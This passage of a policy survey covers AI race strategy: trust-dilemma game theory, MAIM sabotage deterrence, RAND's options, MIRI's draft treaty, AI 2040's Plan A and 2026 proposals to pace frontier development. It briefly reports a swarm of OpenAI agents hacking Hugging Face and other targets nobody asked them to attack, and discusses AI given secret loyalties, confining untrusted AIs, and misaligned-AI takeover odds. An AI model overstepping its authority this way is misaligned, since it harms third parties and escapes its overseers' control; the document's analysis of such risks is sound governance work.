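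Katzke and Futerman also deny that a race is inevitable. They describe superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks *p* is greater than one in nine.

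That threshold is low because a state that races alone gains little. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner would presumably put the value of winning alone very high, since he expects American institutions to use the victory well. So the two sides disagree more about what happens after somebody wins than about game theory.

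In a model by RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, states keep accelerating AI development until they have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. This is compatible with a trust dilemma between states that do not yet trust each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

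Neither side could trust the other without some way to check that it was holding back. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That distinction looks doubtful in 2026, when companies use the same general-purpose models to serve customers and to research the next generation.

### Who would control the winner's AI

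A country that wins the race and keeps control of its AI could still lose its democracy. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat domestic opponents, so Katzke and Futerman fear that the few people in charge of it could stage a coup. The project's speed and secrecy would leave the public little chance to set limits beforehand.

Aschenbrenner answers that private control would be worse, because a chief executive with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The American armed forces could already seize power, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained them. By contrast, he says, the laboratories' special governance arrangements collapsed when first tested. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, and hopes allied countries would act as a further check.

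This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a company, but it relies on a safeguard that AI may remove. Aschenbrenner himself warns that a dictator's robotic army would obey every order, and an American president's would too unless its designers made it refuse illegal ones.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has examined this danger in detail. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal only to them. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties. A few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. The paper recommends building AI that refuses to help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the best systems.

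The last recommendation is hard to reconcile with one secret national project. In 2024, Forethought researchers also considered whether the West should have a single AGI project, and leaned against it. They thought it would concentrate power and that its effects on security and the race with China were unclear.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours a joint project run by several countries over the other feasible options. Compared with regulated private companies, such a project could reduce racing, leave more time for safety and improve security, but it could also lead to abuse of power and less innovation. The governments could act as a check on one another, as Aschenbrenner hopes allies would, but only if each could stop the others from misusing the AI.

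Amodei returned to the problem in 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His central demand, according to The Decoder, is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This principle will be hard to enforce, because the government it is supposed to restrain may also control the AI.

### Whether the race has a winner

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, calls Amodei's entente a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but he expects both sides to lose if either builds AGI before anyone can control it, which he sees as the main danger. He thinks scaling quickly will probably lead to this outcome, since AGI seems closer than a solution to alignment. He also thinks that if the West races, China almost certainly will too.

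Tegmark proposes developing "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own protection, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could build AGI only after showing quantitatively that they could control it. The United States and China could later align their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

One reader replied that the real disagreement is about which danger is greater, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears dictatorship far more may accept a considerable risk of losing control to prevent it. Tegmark answers that racing would not give such a person the protection they want, because an AI that nobody controls would overthrow democracies and dictatorships alike. His argument holds only if alignment will come too late, which Amodei denies. Tegmark's alternative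 has also become harder to implement. He assumed that regulators could separate useful tools from AGI, but in 2026 many of the most useful systems are general-purpose agents.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Abiri criticizes the related idea that countries should drop safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if safety rules significantly slow development, a temporary burst of speed produces a lasting lead, and being first adds more security than careless development takes away.

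His evidence against a lasting lead is that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one, on a popular ranking by users, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and, in 2024, almost twelve times as much private investment. On a standard test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. These figures probably exaggerate how far China caught up, because gaps on a test shrink when both sides approach a perfect score. A large gap can also remain in one skill when the gap in others has nearly closed, as it did for Kimi K3 in hacking. But measurements of the lead in months support his conclusion that leads are short.

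On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that well-designed environmental rules have encouraged innovation in other industries. This evidence is weaker for AI, where the most important precaution may be to delay a model for months. His argument also applies better to American policy than to Aschenbrenner or Amodei, who both want tight control of the most powerful AI. On the third assumption, all three agree that a careless victory could be disastrous.

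People also disagree about whether describing the race helps create it. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that presenting AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. In November 2024, five months after he published his essays, a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Nobody knows how much he influenced the recommendation, and a commission on competition with China was already receptive to the idea.

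### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of attack as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that the same danger could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sees a rival close to dominating the world through AI sabotages the rival's project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Knowing this should deter every state from seeking dominance.

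Hendrycks and his co-authors say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Under their proposal, states would still compete by using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and would work together to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop a rival from finishing a weapon rather than to punish it for using one, so a closer precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. Nuclear deterrence also lasted after both sides had the bomb, whereas MAIM stops working once a state has a superintelligence that can protect itself.

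### What the threat requires

For MAIM to work, states have to see what their rivals are doing. Large data centres are hard to hide, but satellites can't detect a better algorithm. Three RAND researchers assessed MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). One of them later wrote, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest inspections, with AI helping to protect each side's secrets. Inspections could calm a standoff, but they require rivals to cooperate, which MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

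Rivals also need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most worried about recursive self-improvement without human involvement. The RAND critics see no obvious threshold. Even METR, with access to private data, could not determine whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own warning threshold, and a foreign government is unlikely to do better.

The threat of sabotage has to be credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors place more weight on covert sabotage, which would not require hundreds of strikes. It would work better against a single centralised project, like the one Aschenbrenner proposes, than against several companies that each make progress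 in many places, as American AI companies do now.

Even a credible threat of sabotage may fail to deter a state if the prize is large enough. Suppose that a state gains *W* if its project succeeds and loses *L* if a rival sabotages it. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, the state gains on average by racing whenever (1 − *s*)*W* is greater than *sL*. If *W* is ten times *L*, sabotage must succeed more than 91% of the time to deter the state. Quiet sabotage that delays the project by a few months makes *L* small, so it deters poorly, though it may still give rivals more time. Destroying a country's data centres makes *L* larger but is much more likely to start a war.

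The threat of sabotage must also not lead to a wider war. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends a clear sequence of responses, so that a cyberattack does not look like the start of a larger attack. It also recommends building data centres in remote places, so that a strike on one would kill fewer people. A state under attack may not respect such a sequence, especially if it thinks it is about to lose its chance of superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

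The RAND critics consider MAIM profoundly destabilising. A state that expects an attack has a reason to build superintelligence faster, because it can then block the attack. The deterrent could therefore speed up the race it is meant to prevent.

The best reply is that MAIM describes the world as it is. Governments could sabotage each other's projects whether or not they adopted the idea as policy, and clear rules might make that less dangerous. But an official policy would encourage them to prepare attacks and to harden their own data centres, which would weaken the threat. David Abecassis of MIRI therefore asked in April 2025 what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, states deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of an agreed slowdown.

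### RAND's plan to keep options open

In September 2026 RAND published a broader strategy for the United States, which it calls "Freedom of Action". As Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it, nobody knows enough about the path to superintelligence to choose one plan now, so the government should spend money on keeping several plans possible. RAND's stated goals are to secure American geopolitical advantage and to ensure that humanity survives "with agency". It sets out seven possible strategies:

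| Family | Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' projects |
| Coexistence | Co-development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China |
| Coexistence | Preparedness | Coordinate informally, release AI in phases and prepare for accidents |
| Denial | Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above agreed thresholds, with checks |
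| Denial | Deterrence | Halt its own frontier development and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
| Denial | Continuity of society | If everything else fails, build self-sustaining settlements that AI would find hard to attack |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to make AI safe |

RAND's version of deterrence is stricter than MAIM, which lets every state keep developing AI short of a bid for dominance.

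The choice depends on five uncertainties, several of which underlie the earlier disputes. Three are whether one country can gain a decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner's plan requires; whether states can jointly restrain themselves, as Katzke and Futerman's requires; and whether states can suppress a rival's programme, as MAIM requires. The other two are how close the danger is and whether people can live safely alongside advanced AI at all.

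For now, RAND recommends that the government learn more about AI systems at home and abroad, develop technology for checking possible agreements, modernise the security services, invest in safety research and write emergency plans. Most of these steps would be useful under almost any strategy. But preparing for one option can make another harder to pursue. If the United States prepares for dominance in case it needs it, China may reasonably conclude that the United States has already chosen dominance, and become less willing to discuss a moratorium.

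RAND's researchers do not all have the same goal. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose making the country resilient enough to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

### Washington and Beijing

Official American policy is closer to acceleration. As Abiri recounts, the government promised in a January 2025 executive order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It has also supported limits on chip exports more readily than global limits on powerful models. Mazarr and Agachi found in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (November 2025) that the country still lacked a comprehensive AI strategy. Clark compares the current approach to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts,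 headlights or brakes.

When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump refused. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that he wanted to stay ahead of China and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The same month, *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that winning guarantees no economic, social or military benefit unless a country knows how it will put better AI to good use. Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of the lead for safety, but Trump's policy continues the race without that purpose.

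China also competes while warning others against racing. Its 2023 rules for generative AI kept strict controls on political content but dropped a proposed licence for every service, a change Abiri links to China's wish to keep up. At the United Nations that July, China urged states to "oppose the use of AI to seek military hegemony". At an AI safety summit in Britain later that year, its representative insisted that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. China supports general principles for responsible AI but resists international rules that might slow its own progress.

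Beijing reacted to the September calls with suspicion, describing them as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI. Amodei's essay had made the calls easy to criticize by warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. To Beijing, a proposal to slow down while keeping China behind looks much like the entente, with China expected to stop competing. Guo's statement rejected the American framing but did not rule out limits that would apply equally to both countries.

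## An agreed halt: MIRI's draft treaty and AI 2040's Plan A

MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky developed the idea of a pivotal act, now mainly seeks limits that bind the United States and China equally. In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a looser deal that would let AI keep improving under joint supervision.

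### From pivotal act to treaty

A pivotal act requires an AI that its builders can trust with an enormous task. In 2017 MIRI began a mostly confidential research programme to make such an AI possible, and it later acknowledged that the programme had largely failed. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reported that MIRI had made public communication and policy change its top priority because it had grown more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time. MIRI had also become a little more hopeful about governments, since policymakers had begun to discuss extinction.

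MIRI also rejects a national race. According to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, Rob Bensinger responded to Aschenbrenner's essays by arguing that the United States should lead an international alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence instead of trying to build it first.

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the fullest public version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction, whoever built it. If they are right, a careful newcomer would not reduce the risk by winning, and would add to it by speeding up the race.

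The draft treaty does not depend on such certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and many experts estimate the risk at about that level. At 10%, however, governments would have to weigh that risk more carefully against the risk that enforcing the treaty leads to war.

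### Limits on computing power and research

The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²², up to those limits | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
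| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the main limit, so nobody could train another model on that scale. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using them, and nobody could prevent this where the weights are public. But the lower limit on further training would stop large improvements to these models.

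Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster is too slow for a banned training run. But at that speed, someone could use the same cluster to break the limit on further training, 10²³ operations, in about 73 days.

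Better algorithms would weaken all these limits. Each year, developers have needed about a third as many operations as the year before to reach a given level of ability. If that continued for a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today, and anyone could complete that run in a week on unmonitored chips. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

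The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. The treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures would probably expose a large secret programme but, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, are much less likely to catch a few people working on an entirely new kind of AI with ordinary computers.

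### Inspections and the use of force

Intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and can probably find one with 10,000. Below 100 chips, the search becomes difficult, and governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and the police. Once the chips were found, inspectors could watch them with cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the work the owner had declared. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

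In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also describes workable ways to check compliance with international agreements on AI, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. MIRI's draft largely avoids this problem by concentrating on training in data centres.

The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, which other states could join later. The draft requires every council member to consent to a surprise inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Refusing would look suspicious, but the other country would still have to accept the uncertainty or act without proof.

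If diplomacy and sanctions fail, the treaty allows any member to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities that a state is using to develop superintelligence, whether or not that state has signed. The attacker may use only necessary force, must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and may not try to take territory or change the government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

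Under Arbital's definition, a treaty that held until researchers solved alignment might count as a pivotal act by a coalition, though Arbital treats even a world government with strong monitoring as a borderline case. The biggest difference is that people would carry it out rather than an AI, so the coalition would not first have to solve alignment, a problem MIRI's research programme failed to solve. MIRI now proposes something close to what Yudkowsky dismissed as impossible when Critch suggested it, though it admits that the political will does not yet exist.

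Force is less threatening to states that have consented to its use. Members accept the same limits they impose on others, and they know in advance what would provoke an attack, whereas under MAIM's threats of sabotage, states would not know this. States outside the treaty have not consented, so to them the coalition would look much like a developer that shuts down its rivals by force.

The unilateralist's curse also remains, because a single member can attack on evidence it finds credible, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, an attacker with a seat could presumably block a finding against itself.

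The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success and agree that their methods work, and governments have addressed other dangers such as misuse and concentrated power. A withdrawing state would have to give 12 months' notice, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and accept that others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms might deter a small country, but they would be hard to impose on the United States or China.

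### How Plan A would work

*AI 2040* shares MIRI's fear of a race but would let AI advance as far as the best human experts before the long pause. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, "not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, and the deal delays it until 2040:

1. **2029:** The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and chip factories declare their purchases and sales, and each country inspects the other's sites. All training of new models stops while inspectors fit devices that can detect it.
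2. **2030:** Research resumes in public. Developers publish almost everything about how they build AI, while customers' use of it stays private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
3. **2030 to 2035:** The United States and China raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate.
4. **2035:** Progress pauses once AI matches the best human experts in every field. These AIs spend years on alignment research inside guarded data centres, with people and AIs from other companies watching them.
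5. **2040:** Regulators judge that alignment has become a mature science and cautiously allow development of superintelligence to resume.

The scenario assumes that American leaders make good decisions, but China has to act in its own interests. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) argues that China would have good reason to accept, since it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. Alexander helped write the scenario but speaks only for himself.

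As in Gan's model, public research would remove much of the reason to race, because no company could keep a breakthrough to itself. Openness would also help outsiders discover whether a company had trained its AI to be secretly loyal to someone.

The plan's final safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?* that China builds its new data centres in Canada, where American forces can reach them, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, close to China. If the deal collapses, the United States and Canada try to seize the Chinese machines, and China destroys them to prevent their capture. In Mongolia, the roles are reversed. Each country therefore loses most of its computing power if it breaks the deal.

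Older data centres at home would soon matter very little. Hamamoto's figures imply that the world has computing power equal to about 280 million H100s when the deal begins and 60 billion in 2034, so the original machines would by then be less than half a percent of the total. The threat is also more credible than a threat to bomb hundreds of sites in a rival's homeland. But each government would have to put its most valuable machines within its rival's reach. In a crisis, each would also be tempted to seize the other's machines before losing its own.

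### Why not halt completely?

*AI 2040* uses the name "Plan S" for an indefinite halt like the one MIRI proposes. It is sympathetic to Plan S and says the plan might be better than Plan A, but prefers Plan A because it expects even a well-run halt to collapse within about a decade. Alexander points out that New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed, the race would resume, and researchers would have learned less about alignment than they could have from more advanced AI.

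Scher and colleagues consider relying on AI for alignment research an irresponsible gamble. A weak AI will not solve the problem quickly, and one strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. Under Plan A, people would confine AIs they cannot fully trust and try to get useful work from them, which Scher and colleagues think is unlikely to succeed.

The choice between MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A depends on how long a treaty can last and how safely people can use AIs as capable as the best experts. Even Plan A's supporters consider it far from safe. The authors who gave figures put the chance that misaligned AI takes over under the plan at 19% to 30%.

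### If talks fail

*AI 2040* also describes what the United States might do without a deal. Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, estimated how well each plan would work if the country tried it from early 2029. Five of the authors separately estimated how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | When it would apply | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
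|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down and can check on each other | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | There is no deal, and the United States sabotages Chinese projects to gain time | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | There is no deal or sabotage, but domestic regulation slows American companies | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | There is no deal or regulation, but the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
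| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, but they help to compare goals. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk of takeover by 4.7 points, while moving them to Plan C+ would lower it by 2 points. On these figures, domestic regulation is the better goal for campaigners only if they are more than about 2.4 times as likely to achieve it as to achieve Plan A. They could also pursue both. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested starting with American regulation and then extending it into an international agreement. It argued that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to copy.

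A government that cannot get a deal could still use its lead to develop AI more slowly. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes a plan in which the US government secures a lead of one to three years and spends that time on safety, much as Aschenbrenner proposed. Greenblatt calls this Plan B, but *AI 2040* uses that name for a different plan, which involves sabotage.

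Such a lead would be hard to get. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Sabotage might gain more time, but *AI 2040* warns that it could start a war, and that a government might carry out the sabotage and then race anyway.

Experts also disagree about what a few months would achieve. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put the chance of an AI takeover under Plan C at about 70%, while their co-author Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. Spending even a short lead on safety is a fairly good fallback if Greenblatt is right, but it would probably still end in disaster if Larsen and Kokotajlo are.

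### Secret projects and better algorithms

Alexander says the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find at least 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the chips they missed. A secret project could use every published advance, so Plan A favours progress from larger data centres over progress from better algorithms. A secret project cannot copy a huge data centre, and governments can switch one off but cannot take back a published algorithm.

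Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher, objects that Plan A leaves a lot of "dry tinder", meaning chips that companies could quickly turn to AI research if the rules broke down. One of the scenario's follow-up notes, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, acknowledges that a different version could limit the number of chips instead, which would also be easier to enforce. Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to eliminate the chips if the deal fails, but it works only if both countries destroy them in time.

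Neither proposal can fully control improvements in technology. Alexander admits that once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university department's computers, governments that distrust each other can no longer rely on inspections. This is one reason he wants Plan A to reach its goals within a couple of decades.

A more immediate problem is that MIRI's draft focuses on training, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. That is no longer true. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people use existing models. That requires more intrusive monitoring, so each year of delay makes a halt harder to verify.

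### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A halt would delay cures and other inventions, but people would keep the AI they already have. In *AI 2040*'s version of Plan S, companies use chips they no longer need for training to run existing models, which roughly doubles the amount of AI available. Plan A gives up less progress than a halt, and *AI 2040* forecasts that the economy would grow by about 50% in 2032 alone under it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute compares that figure to "science fantasy". If growth is much slower, the public will have less reason to support the deal, though the safety argument does not depend on the forecast.

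Both proposals would also give governments new powers over researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi accepts that large problems have real costs but refuses to equate such measures with authoritarianism.

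This answers the objection only in part. A treaty run by two governments could protect their dominance for as long as it lasted, and each could veto attempts to change it. Plan A spreads AI much more widely, but in 2040 people begin to hand over so many institutions and machines to AI that they could no longer shut it all down. If they have misjudged the AI's alignment, they cannot undo the handover.

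### The politics in late 2026

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* reported that the bill's penalties would be comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

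*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The bill would therefore ban AGI as well, and companies would probably argue over whether existing models already qualify. MIRI's limits on training are cruder but easier to apply. Sanders's office called the bill "forthcoming" in its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. President Trump, who rejected even a slower pace that month, would be very unlikely to sign it.

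Britain is seeking a more modest agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

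None of these measures limits how powerful an AI a company may train. They are closer to the first stage of Scher and colleagues' path to a treaty, in which the United States and China issue a joint declaration and begin to share information. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries' support. The G20 has so far put more emphasis on growth. Its *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina the day before Sanders announced his bill, opens with AI's potential to raise productivity and revive factories.

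## Pacing the frontier: the slowdown of 2026

Before any government had agreed to limit AI, the people building it began asking to slow, but not halt, the growth of its capabilities so that safety work could keep up. They called this pacing. Between July and November 2026, the idea went from an employees' letter to a six-week delay at one company and draft principles for a law.

### From an open letter to a call to slow down

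In July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The signers included Dario Amodei and several chief scientists and company co-founders, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

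The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, without calling for a slowdown yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this request should have been uncontroversial, because companies and governments that might need to cooperate have to prepare in advance. Many opponents ignored the distinction. They called the signatories naive about China and asked why AI companies wanted Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

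On 12 September Amodei went further and wrote that companies had to slow down now. He cited the recent acceleration in progress as AI helped to build its successors, and an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet. Other companies, including Anthropic, had had milder incidents, and he urged them all to act as if OpenAI's had been their own.

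Amodei still thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weaker models of the time. Now that models are stronger, he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to value time more today than in 2023, but a pause then could still have helped. Companies could have used it to improve their security, and governments to write laws, neither of which required stronger models.

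Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, and find ways to check that everyone complies.

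Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, Berkowitz reported. Sam Altman agreed the same day. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Later that month, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

More details came on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay and Altman and Greg Brockman published their own. Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a power to pace the frontier. Under his proposal, the government could block a release, or even training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

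### The tools

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Without embedded evaluators, a rival has to take a company's word that it has slowed down. Such access could have helped in METR's October review of Anthropic, where the reviewers had to rely on the company's own account of its models. Evaluators can reveal that a company has broken a promise, but under Amodei's plan the government holds the power to stop it.

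Amodei suggests a legally required waiting period before companies may use any new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve its successors. The period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds the next without human involvement or understanding, while leaving companies free to use AI for routine work such as filtering data. During the wait, researchers could still use the previous model.

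The rule would need a clear definition of "significantly greater". Otherwise, a company could improve its models in many small steps and argue that no single step triggered the wait. The rule would also have to specify which work counts as improving a successor, since the same coding assistant can repair a website or speed up a training run.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days after it trains each model that "advances the frontier". It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says he will postpone it further if necessary. He wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve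 its alignment, and says no incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to work such as alignment.

The AI Futures Project prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A capped company could still use as many chips as it liked to serve customers, but would have fewer for experiments and training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, contrasts this with Amodei's fifth principle, under which the government would block models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland expects disputes whenever a government has to decide whether a model is safe enough, because risk assessment is still immature. A cap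 avoids that judgement because inspectors can count chips, though they would have to distinguish research from ordinary use. Better algorithms would also let a company do more under the same cap, as they would under MIRI's draft treaty.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that empowering people is the reason to keep building AI and also a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, a requirement close to Amodei's fifth principle.

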